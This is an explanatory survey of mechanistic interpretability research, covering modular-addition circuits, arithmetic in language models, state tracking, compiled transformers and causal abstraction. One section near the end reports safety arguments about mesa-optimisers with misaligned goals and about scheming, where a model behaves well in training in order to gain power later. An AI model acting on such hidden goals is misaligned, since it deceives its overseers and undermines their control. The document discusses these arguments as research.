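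The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. With 12 numbers on a circle, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is the position of 3. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it needs two identities to add them:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

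For 240° and 210°, these give

(−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0
(−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

which is the point at 90°. Each possible answer then gets a score equal to the cosine of its distance from that point. The score is 1 for 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9.

A lead of 0.13 is small, and with 113 numbers on the circle it would be less than 0.002. The network therefore uses several circles with different steps and adds the scores. On a second 12-number circle with steps of 150°, 2 and 4 score −0.87, so their total over both circles is 0. The correct answer, 3, totals 2, and no wrong answer totals more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles.

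A sum of five cosine waves, one per circle, explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. The interventions are better evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%. The feed-forward layer affects the output through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. When Nanda and colleagues deleted only these directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

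The same network had used a different mechanism earlier in training. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised the training pairs and did badly on new ones. Over the next 8,000 passes, the loss on the training pairs stayed flat, but removing the five frequencies raised that loss by more and more. So the network was switching from recalling answers to calculating them with angles, while its answers to the training pairs stayed the same. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only later, when a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

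### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and found another one in similar networks with n = 59. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, and attention can do this multiplication. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights in some networks so that the attention layer could only add the vectors for a and b, and these networks still learned the task.

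They did it by finding the point halfway between the two numbers and doubling its angle. For 8 and 7 on the 12-number circle, that point lies in the direction of 225°. Doubling gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, so the answer is again 3. For 0 and 3, the halfway point is at 45°, which doubles to 90°. All the pairs whose answer is 3 have halfway points on one line through the centre. The area around that line looks like two opposite slices of pizza, which gave the algorithm its name.

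Doubling an angle t doesn't require multiplying inputs together. The network can use the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and two ReLU units are enough for an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

The weakness of the Pizza is that opposite numbers meet at the centre, which has no angle. The pairs 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 both end up there, although the answers are 2 and 4. Pairs that are almost opposite land near the centre and produce weak scores. If w is the angle of one step, the two algorithms give an answer c these scores:

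Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Using several circles can make up for this. With n = 59, two numbers 29 apart have an extra factor of only 0.03 on the circle with the smallest step, but almost 1 on a circle with twice that step.

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to design two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares the effects of small changes to the vectors for a and b on an output score. In the Pizza these effects match, because only the sum of the vectors matters. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b. It is low for the Pizza, where that difference largely determines the score. They also rebuilt each network's embeddings from only its three main circles and measured the remaining accuracy.

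| | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Algorithm, according to Zhong and colleagues | Pizza | Clock |

With a single circle, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at certain values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The learned-attention network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

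The Pizza formula explained just over 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores for each isolated circle. But the Clock formula explained about 75%, even though this network can't run the Clock algorithm. So even if a formula explains most of the variance, that is weak evidence that the network uses it until someone has tried a rival formula on the same network.

Zhong and colleagues tested what determines which algorithm a network learns by training transformers whose attention mixed fixed and learned weights. As the learned share increased, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher learned share, perhaps because extra width helps the feed-forward layers more than attention. Some networks in between may run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

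Perhaps neither algorithm is typical. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. But a network counted as clearly circular only if it had almost pure waves in its four main embedding directions, so one whose circles were mixed together would have failed too.

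### Is there one algorithm underneath?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one template. ("Universal" here means common to all networks trained on the task, not Turing-complete.) The template comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, to add 8 and 7 modulo 12, note that their sum, 15, leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 3, so the answer is 3.

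This doesn't work for 59 or 113, because primes have no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which a neuron responds to a group of numbers close together on its circle instead of all the numbers with a given remainder. Each circle narrows down the possible answers, and the right one is where the groups overlap.

They prove that the number of circles this takes grows only with the logarithm of n. For n = 113, their bound implies that four randomly chosen circles have at least a 50% chance of scoring every wrong answer more than 10% below the right one. Four is close to the five circles in Nanda and colleagues' network.

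McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and purely feed-forward networks with one to four layers. Across a wide range of these networks, they could replace the neurons' activity with fitted waves without lowering accuracy. When n was 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured circles that correspond to exact remainders. This is good evidence for the template, but the template doesn't specify how a network computes the waves. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, which a programmer can write with a queue or a linked list, and accept that either Clock or Pizza circuits, which are quite different mechanisms, could fill in the details.

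Feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings use about n/2 circles, one for every possible frequency. Adding trainable embeddings or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same mechanism. They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the feed-forward neurons, one frequency at a time. These inputs would form a circle if attention had already added the angles, but in both networks they formed a filled disc, as the halfway points between pairs of points on a circle do. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, they also found almost no difference between those with fixed attention and those with learned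 attention. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

They did get a different shape from networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which takes four dimensions to describe, compared with two for the disc. They still count the torus as part of the same family as the disc, because flattening it in the right way produces the disc.

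There is strong evidence that attention doesn't finish adding the angles by itself. But Nanda and colleagues had attributed that work to attention and the feed-forward layer together, so most of their account could still be correct. The two networks could also use their shared disc differently, since *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, found that models with similar representations can differ fundamentally in how those representations function. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find that the neurons' activity depends on a − b in both networks, which weakens one of the main contrasts between them. But the shared disc doesn't explain why cutting the embeddings down to three circles harmed only one of the two. Clock and Pizza therefore look more alike than they did in 2023, though differences remain.

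A choice of coordinates can also make one mechanism look like two. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, unlike those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, or 5. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, the mix of frequencies becomes a few circles, as in addition.

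### Addition in language models

Language models learn addition from ordinary text, along with everything else, and researchers have described what they learn in three ways.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced which internal features influence which others in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. For addition, they found parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, suppose the first path estimates a sum from 88 to 97. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the model can reach 95 without carrying a 1.

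But when someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its explanation matches what people write about addition, not the paths Lindsey and colleagues traced.

An intervention could distinguish the two methods. Suppose a researcher changed only the last-digit path, so that it computed the last digit of 6 + 1. The parallel paths would then give 97, the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 7. The school method would give 87, because 6 + 1 leaves nothing to carry.

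In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues describe a model that does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics instead of an algorithm. They sorted neurons by the simple patterns the neurons respond to or promote. For instance, one neuron in layer 30 pushes the output towards "5", "05" and "005", and they classify it partly as a neuron for results from 4 to 6. No such neuron can add on its own, but many together can favour the right answer.

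Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), reach nearly the opposite conclusion about three mid-sized language models. They found that the models represent numbers as a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of different periods, and they argue that the models add by running the Clock on this helix. A model could in principle add using the line alone, but in GPT-J, one of the three, positions on the line are noisy, and preliminary results suggest that this method would be considerably less accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the line to a slide rule and the circles to decimal digits.

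These accounts partly overlap. A number's position on a circle of period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the line gives an estimate of its size. Neurons that read such a helix could easily seem to follow separate rules for ranges and last digits. The remaining dispute is whether the model computes the angle of a + b from the angles of a and b, as the Clock requires, or combines separate rules that happen to agree on the answer.

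Carrying is a problem for all three accounts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues that because carrying is essential to the usual algorithm, the addition circuits found so far may be only an incidental part of what models do. Yan (2025) could decode carries from a model's internal states but didn't show that the model uses them. The objection is strongest if models follow the usual algorithm. They could instead combine an estimate with the last digit, which gives the right answer without a carry if the estimate is precise enough.

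*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives better causal evidence that circles matter. It studies how Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts, such as which month comes six months after August. Llama appears to do ordinary base-10 addition first, using circles of period 2, 5 and 10, whereas a network trained only on such questions might use a 12-step circle. The researchers trained probes on plain addition to find these circles in layer 18. When they changed the positions on the circles while Llama answered cyclic questions, the answers moved to the numbers they had chosen. The probes had never been trained on cyclic questions, so they are unlikely to have merely picked up a coincidence in the training data.

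Even so, circles aren't inevitable. *Convergent Evolution* found that in models trained from scratch on addition, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determines whether wave-like representations appear. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and which representation results depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

### Keeping track of a changing order

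The five-object task from earlier sections gives a clearer example of two mechanisms in the same kind of model. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 rearrangements. In most experiments they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, but they also tried GPT-2 and models of other sizes.

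They began by working out what several possible algorithms would look like from inside. A model that applied the rearrangements one at a time would need a layer for each. The models they trained instead showed signs of one of these two methods:

- The associative algorithm is the pairwise shortcut that Liu and colleagues had proved possible. It needs seven rounds for 100 rearrangements.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, then finds the rest of the answer by combining pairs.

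The parity step narrows the six possible orders of three objects to three. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two objects gives BAC, and swapping the last two then gives BCA. An even number of swaps, such as these two, can only lead to ABC, BCA or CAB. A model can count the swaps in a few early layers, however long the list is, but parity alone doesn't determine which of the three orders is right.

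To test this, Li and colleagues used an interchange intervention, which copies an internal state from a model's run on one input into its run on another. The inputs were two lists that differed only in the first rearrangement. At one layer at a time, they copied the states at the first several positions and checked whether the answer changed to match the run the states came from. The number of positions they had to copy grew exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the stretch of the list that a state summarises.

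In parity-associative models, copying too few positions in the middle layers produced answers that were wrong specifically in their parity. Results from probes, small classifiers trained to read information from internal states, were consistent with this. The probes could read the parity from early layers in these models, but in associative models they could read it only at the last layer or not at all. The parity-associative models also had attention heads that picked out the rearrangements with an odd number of swaps.

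The evidence for each algorithm is that the model shows the patterns it predicts, but this doesn't measure how much of the model's output the algorithm explains. Li and colleagues call the patterns necessary but not sufficient, and say the real mechanisms are probably more complicated. The tests are still good evidence against a step-by-step method and against a fully parallel one, which could in theory handle three objects in a fixed number of layers.

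Models of both types were perfect up to about the training length, so their answers on those lists don't distinguish them. Beyond that length, the associative models generally stayed accurate on longer lists than the others did. The others still got the parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the order wrong.

Which method a model learned depended partly on chance, and changing only the order of the training examples could switch it. Architecture and starting weights had a large effect, but model size had little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they weren't.

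Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, even a pretrained Pythia model that would normally have learned the associative one. Training from scratch on artificial documents in which some rearrangements tended to occur together always led to the associative algorithm. Documents made of random rearrangements had no effect. It remains open whether language models use either method to follow a situation described in ordinary text.

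## What are hand-built models good for?

Hand-built models give researchers hypotheses to test on trained models. For example, Li and colleagues could look for the pairwise shortcut because Liu and colleagues had already proved that it exists. Researchers also use hand-built models to refute claims that transformers can't do something, to show how few layers or steps a task can take, and to check interpretability tools on networks whose mechanism they already know. These models also bear on arguments about AI safety, although they support less there than one might expect.

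### Counterexamples, upper limits and hypotheses

One construction is enough to refute the claim that no transformer can do a task. For example, Zhang and colleagues' hand-set weights for BERT showed that its failures on logic puzzles didn't come from a weak architecture. They didn't refute the weaker claim that BERT doesn't learn to reason from the training examples it was given. The construction also has to use the design the claim is about, so a looped machine like Giannou and colleagues' doesn't refute a claim about a single forward pass.

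A construction with k layers also proves that k layers are enough for the task. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) gives a construction that adds two n-digit numbers in n + 2 layers. The difficult part is carrying. A column produces a carry if its digits add up to more than 9, blocks one if they add up to less than 9, and passes on any carry from the column to its right if they add up to exactly 9. In 9,999 + 1, the last column produces a carry that travels through the other three. The construction passes carries from column to column through its layers.

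Lee and colleagues' construction doesn't show that addition needs n + 2 layers, and they don't claim that it does. Like a single column, a pair of neighbouring columns produces, blocks or passes on a carry, so a network could combine columns in pairs, as in the five-object task. For 64-digit numbers that takes six rounds, while the construction has 66 layers. Proving that a task needs a network of a certain size requires ruling out every smaller network, as Hampe and colleagues did for one kind of dictionary lookup.

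A construction is most useful as a hypothesis about trained models when it predicts something that other methods don't, such as the overshooting on large inputs that von Oswald and colleagues found. But a researcher who considers only one construction may wrongly conclude that a model uses it. The Clock formula, for example, fit a Pizza network fairly well.

### Tracr as a laboratory

People who study the mechanisms of trained networks usually can't check their conclusions, because nobody knows the right answer. In one of the best-known cases, researchers worked out by hand how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". They described a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) later found that some components outside this circuit affect the output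 more than some inside it.

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) proposed testing interpretability tools on compiled transformers, because researchers know where a compiled network stores every variable and which layer computes it. One example program finds the fraction of symbols so far that are x. On the input x, a, c, x, it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Of the 14 numbers the compiled network has at each position, twelve hold the input, one records whether the symbol is an x, and one holds the answer. If a tool located the answer before the layer that computes it, researchers would know the tool was wrong.

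Trained networks often seem to store more features than they have coordinates by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. To produce this in a compiled network, Lindner and colleagues froze its weights and trained a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Every layer read and wrote through this matrix. The training penalised wrong answers and any difference between each layer's output and that of the same layer in the original network.

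The x-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. In a version with 8, the matrix mostly kept separate directions for the variables that matter. It dropped the codes for a and c, which the task doesn't need, and packed the codes for position into overlapping directions.

A sorting program gave a less convenient result. To find each number's place in the sorted list, the program counts how many numbers are smaller, then moves the number there. The compressed network was still almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean the same direction). The original network used a separate coordinate for each possible place, while the compressed one seemed to store the place as a single number.

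The compressed network probably still sorts by the same method, so its encoding changed more than its algorithm. The encoding changed even though all the other weights were frozen and the training rewarded staying close to the original. Lindner and colleagues point out that the compiler's labels are then no longer an exact answer key.

### Finding a circuit that is already known

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used two compiled networks to test ACDC, a program that searches for circuits automatically. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a "corrupted" input, for which the task doesn't arise, and runs the network again. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection. The remaining connections form the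 proposed circuit.

One compiled network found the fraction of x's and the other reversed a list. ACDC scored poorly on both, although on reversal it did better than the two methods Conmy and colleagues compared it with. When they replaced signals with zeros instead of with signals from corrupted inputs, ACDC recovered the compiled circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero.

The perfect score is probably because unused parts of a compiled network output exactly zero, so replacing their output with zero changes nothing. Trained networks rarely have such parts, so the score is weak evidence that zeros would work on them. Someone who chose a method by its results on compiled networks might choose the wrong one.

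### Training a network to hold a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues make this objection more generally. Most of the weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, none of its features are in superposition, and it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. Lindner and colleagues' compression does not remove the components that are completely zero. InterpBench, which is meant to solve this problem, contains 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to implement known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 come from compiled programs and one is a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for names.

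For each program, they take the compiled network and a new one that usually has more attention heads. They assign every component of the compiled circuit to a component of the new network, which leaves some components of the new network without a role. Training then has three goals:

1. The new network gives the right answer.
2. If an interchange intervention copies the state of an assigned component from a run on another input, the output changes exactly as it does in the compiled network.
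3. If the intervention copies the state of a component without a role, the answer stays the same.

Suppose the main input is x, a, c, x and the other input is a, x, c, a. Copying the component that marks the x's should change the answers from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. Copying a spare attention head should change nothing.

Only the third goal is new. An earlier method by Geiger and colleagues (2022) used the first two but never tested the spare components, so those components could do part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues found that they often did. With the third goal added, copying the state of any one spare component usually changed none of the outputs, and at most 9% of them, in the 16 program-based networks they evaluated in detail.

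### How realistic are these networks?

Gupta and colleagues measured how much the weight distributions of an InterpBench network and a compiled one differed from that of an ordinarily trained network, with 0 meaning identical. On the task of finding the fraction of x's, the InterpBench network scored 0.16 and the compiled one 6.87. The researchers also ran ACDC on networks of each kind, disabled the parts it rejected at various thresholds, and measured the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the results for ordinarily trained networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for InterpBench networks and 0.57 with those for compiled ones.

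This is good evidence that the weights resemble trained weights, but not that ordinary training would produce these circuits, because the training forced the networks to follow programs chosen in advance. With ordinary training, a network might solve the same task using many overlapping rules of thumb. A tool designed to find a tidy program could then do well on InterpBench and badly on that network.

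The answer key, which marks some components as spare, also has some errors, depending on the test. When Gupta and colleagues set the spare components of one network to zero one at a time, at least half of them changed 75% or more of the outputs. Replacing a single spare component with its average value had almost no effect, but replacing all of them at once lowered accuracy in most of the networks. In the network that computes the fraction of x's, none of the answers stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a large error for a number between 0 and 1.

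Gupta and colleagues note that such drastic changes can push any network into states it never normally reaches. Spare components might also back each other up, which tests of one component at a time would miss. To discourage such backups, they intervened on a random half of the spare components at once while training most of the networks they added later.

They used the 16 networks to compare ACDC with four other methods of finding circuits. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score for the other method, with ties counting as half.

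| Method | How it finds the circuit | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the effect of each connection from gradients | 91.0% |
| Subnetwork probing, components | Trains a mask that switches components off | 74.2% |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Smooths the gradient estimates | 55.5% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | Trains a mask that switches connections off | 54.1% |

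Conmy and colleagues' smaller comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, hadn't shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. But part of the new ranking may come from how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these networks were very small, perhaps because training continued until the interventions worked perfectly. Such small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

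So a tool's failure on these networks is hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in such simple networks won't give faithful results in large language models. Lindner and colleagues likewise treat tests on compiled models as a "minimum bar", but mention that a method might depend on features only real models have. A failure is therefore a good reason to doubt the tool, though someone should first check whether an oddity of the test network caused it. Success shows only that the tool can work when a network contains a neat circuit.

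In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) calibrated a new test against known answers before applying it to language models. The test is meant to show whether two networks use the same algorithm, even if the algorithm is unknown. It makes variants of each network that should share its mechanism, then checks whether each network's internal states are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If they are closer only about half the time, the score is near 1.

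For the calibration, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They used the InterpBench technique to make 100 trained variants of each program. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the task with John and Mary, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. The low score between families agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in them, and the calibration makes it easier to trust.

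### Networks that convert to programs

InterpBench starts from a program and trains a network to follow it. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) trains a network without specifying the program in advance, but restricts the network so that a computer can convert the trained network into Python.

As in Tracr, each variable has its own coordinates and the feed-forward layers are lookup tables. In the basic version, every variable takes one of a fixed set of values. Each attention head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A table pairs each query value with one key value, and the head copies the value variable from the nearest position whose key matches. The choices of variables and table entries are discrete, so gradient descent can't adjust them in small steps. Training instead adjusts probabilities over the options and gradually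 concentrates them on one option per choice. At the end, the most probable options become the program.

On short inputs, this method found programs that were more than 99% accurate on five of seven algorithmic tasks. They weren't always programs a person would write. One sorting program, about 300 lines long, has an attention head that looks for a 1 when the program is filling the first places in the list and for a 4 when filling later ones. If the head finds the number, the program becomes more likely to output it there. Friedman and colleagues describe the learned programs as a mixture of sensible strategies and brittle heuristics.

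People can read the mechanism of a Transformer Program, but that doesn't make the right mechanism easier to learn. Friedman and colleagues could write perfect programs by hand for many tasks on which training failed. Ordinary transformers did better than the trained programs on most of the algorithmic tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

Lee and colleagues found that accuracy had also hidden some of the failures. One program, which counts how often each symbol in a list occurs, was perfect on a sample of test inputs but answered 6 when given seven 4s. Its code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label for 7 to output, because no training example had that answer. After they retrained with more large counts, all five of their networks were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

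Reading the code helped less when the programs were longer. For the task of ranking symbols by how often they occur, the programs had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes but not the whole algorithm. Sharpening the choices could also make a network much less accurate. At one point in training, an addition network that could still mix several choices was 90.5% accurate, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2% of the answers right.

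### Learned search in AI safety arguments

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which they called a mesa-optimiser. Such a network would search through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on a goal represented inside it. They worried that this goal could agree with the intended one on the training data but differ from it elsewhere.

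This argument requires that weights for such a search exist, that training reaches them, and that the search has the wrong goal. A construction can establish the first. The gradient-descent layer is a small optimiser inside a transformer, and Turkcan's Loom can run a Sudoku solver, so multiplying matrices and predicting tokens doesn't prevent a network from containing an optimiser. But the layer optimises only its fit to a few examples, and Loom reads its solver from the input, so neither is close to a language model with plans of its own.

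Constructions also show how much computation a search could require. The gradient-descent network needs a layer for each step, so a long search of that kind wouldn't fit in one forward pass. A model could continue the search in a chain of thought or use a more parallel method.

How much should a construction change someone's estimate of the risk? Let E be the claim that suitable weights exist and H the claim that training will produce a network that runs such a search. H can't be true unless E is, so

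P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E)

Suppose someone gives H a probability of 10%. If they were already 95% sure that the weights exist, a proof raises their probability for H to only 10.5%. If they were only 20% sure, it rises to 50%. A construction therefore matters most to people who doubted that learned search was possible. Anyone who already accepted that transformers can run arbitrary programs learns very little from it, because weights also exist for countless programs that don't search or that have harmless goals.

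To go further, one needs reasons to expect training to prefer search, and Hubinger and colleagues gave some. A search procedure can work in situations that the training data don't cover. It can also replace a long list of rules with something more compact, which matters if training favours simple solutions. They also recognised that gradient descent has to be able to reach the search procedure through a series of small changes. The experiments on parity and SCAN show that this is an obstacle, since training missed good programs that were known to exist.

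A related dispute is about whether the number of possible solutions of a given kind shows how likely training is to produce one. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considered the argument that training might give a capable model a reason to behave well during training to gain power later, because many different goals would do so. He found a loose version of this argument fairly persuasive and estimated the chance of such an outcome at about 25% under certain conditions. Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than succeed on it. This is a strong objection to treating all possible solutions as equally likely, but it doesn't show that harmful goals are unlikely, since training could favour them for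 other reasons.

Experiments on trained networks are more informative. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the transformer in the chess program Leela on puzzles that call for planning. A probe on the network's internal states could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, and interfering with the states at squares involved in future moves affected the network's choice unusually strongly. So training can produce some look-ahead within a single forward pass. But Leela's network learned from the results of a separate search program, which encourages imitating search much more directly than training on ordinary text would.

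In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. The transformers learned to do this when the training examples were carefully chosen, but they had more trouble as the graphs grew, and making them larger didn't solve the problem.

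## What evidence would show that a model learned the mechanism?

To support their claim that the chess network Leela looks ahead, Jenner and colleagues decoded a future move from the network's internal states and then altered those states. Claims that a network learned a particular program usually rest on the same two kinds of evidence. Accuracy on new inputs is weaker evidence than either. The strongest case also rules out other programs that would pass the same tests.

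### What longer inputs and probes can show

Testing a network on longer inputs can refute a claim about its mechanism. If it fails at parity on strings of 30 symbols, it doesn't run the flipping procedure on those strings, even if it does on shorter ones. Success rules out methods that fail beyond the training lengths, but it doesn't show which of the methods that work at all lengths the network uses.

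The longer inputs also have to be hard enough. In the 2024 study that used C-RASP to predict length generalisation, transformers failed to determine whether the last symbol other than e was a b. Huang and colleagues trained a transformer on an equivalent task for their 2026 work on decompiling, and it was 100% accurate at up to three times the training length. They suggest it succeeded because they hadn't designed the test set to be especially hard. If a, b and e are equally likely, the deciding symbol is among the last ten in all but one string in 59,000, so a network could do very well without looking further back.

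Probes test whether a program's variables are present in the network. For the flipping procedure, a probe would look for the prefix parity, the parity of all the symbols up to a given position. If no probe can find it at any layer, the network probably doesn't run the procedure. But a network can contain information that it never uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The rest of the model never uses this neuron, so removing it would change nothing, yet a probe could decode gender from it perfectly. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers compiled a large catalogue of information that probes could decode. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that such findings still need careful interpretation.

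### Copying one state in the parity network

A researcher can test whether a network uses the prefix parity by changing that parity inside the network and seeing what happens to the answer. Suppose the network runs on 1, 1, 0 (the base input). The researcher replaces its internal state at the second position with the state at the same position from a run on 0, 1, 0 (the source input). Both inputs have a 1 in second place, so the copied state can differ from the original only in what the second position has picked up from the first.

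| | Base: 1, 1, 0 | Source: 0, 1, 0 | Base with the copied state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second symbol | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prefix parity at the second position | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer if the network flips a bit | Even | Odd | Odd |
| Answer if the network counts all the symbols at once | Even | Odd | Even |

If the network flips a bit, the third position reads a 1 instead of a 0, and its own symbol doesn't change the bit, so the answer becomes odd. If the network adds up all the symbols at once, the second position still contributes a 1, so the answer stays even.

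The researcher has to copy the state after the network has computed the prefix parity at the second position and before the third position reads it. A copy made earlier contains only the symbol, and a copy made later comes after the third position already has the old bit. Either way, the answer stays the same even if the network flips a bit. An unchanged answer is therefore good evidence against flipping only if the researcher has tried every layer.

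A changed answer rules out counting all the symbols at once, but other methods remain. One of them is the pairwise shortcut that Li and colleagues found in their models. On eight symbols, it can work like this. The last position first combines its own symbol with the seventh. It then adds the result from position 6, which covers symbols 5 and 6, and finally the result from position 4, which covers the first four. The answer never uses what position 5 has worked out about earlier symbols. Suppose the base and the source differ only in their first symbol, and the researcher copies one position's state at the right moment:

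| Method | Copy position 4 | Copy position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a bit at each 1 | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Combine in pairs | Answer changes | No change |
| Count all at once | No change | No change |

No test of final answers could distinguish a network that keeps a running total from one that flips a bit, so a researcher would have to look at a later internal state. If the base is 1, 1, 0 and the source is 0, 0, 0, copying the second position's state from the source into the base should lower the third position's total from 2 to 0, whereas a single bit would stay at 0.

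All of this requires researchers to think of the rival algorithms first. Sun and Toneva's test avoids that step because it compares two networks without identifying either one's algorithm. In principle, a researcher could use it to compare a trained network with hand-built networks, one for each known algorithm. Low scores against all of them would suggest that the trained network uses a different algorithm.

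### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind such tests. It treats both the program and the network as chains of cause and effect. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if, under some translation between their states, changing a state in the network has the same result as making the corresponding change in the program.

Interchange accuracy measures how closely a network meets this condition. For a base input b and a source input s, let h be the part of the network that is supposed to hold the program's variable v. Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs (b, s) for which

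N(b, with h taken from s) = A(b, with v taken from s)

where N is the network's output and A is the program's. A score of 1 means that the network responded as the program does on every pair tested.

A score is hard to judge without knowing what a network with a different mechanism would get. For example, suppose we test whether the second position holds the prefix parity in a network that counts all the symbols at once. The network would score 50% on random pairs, because it agrees with the flipping program whenever the base and the source have the same first symbol. It would score 0% on pairs that differ only in the first symbol. So the choice of pairs can matter as much as their number.

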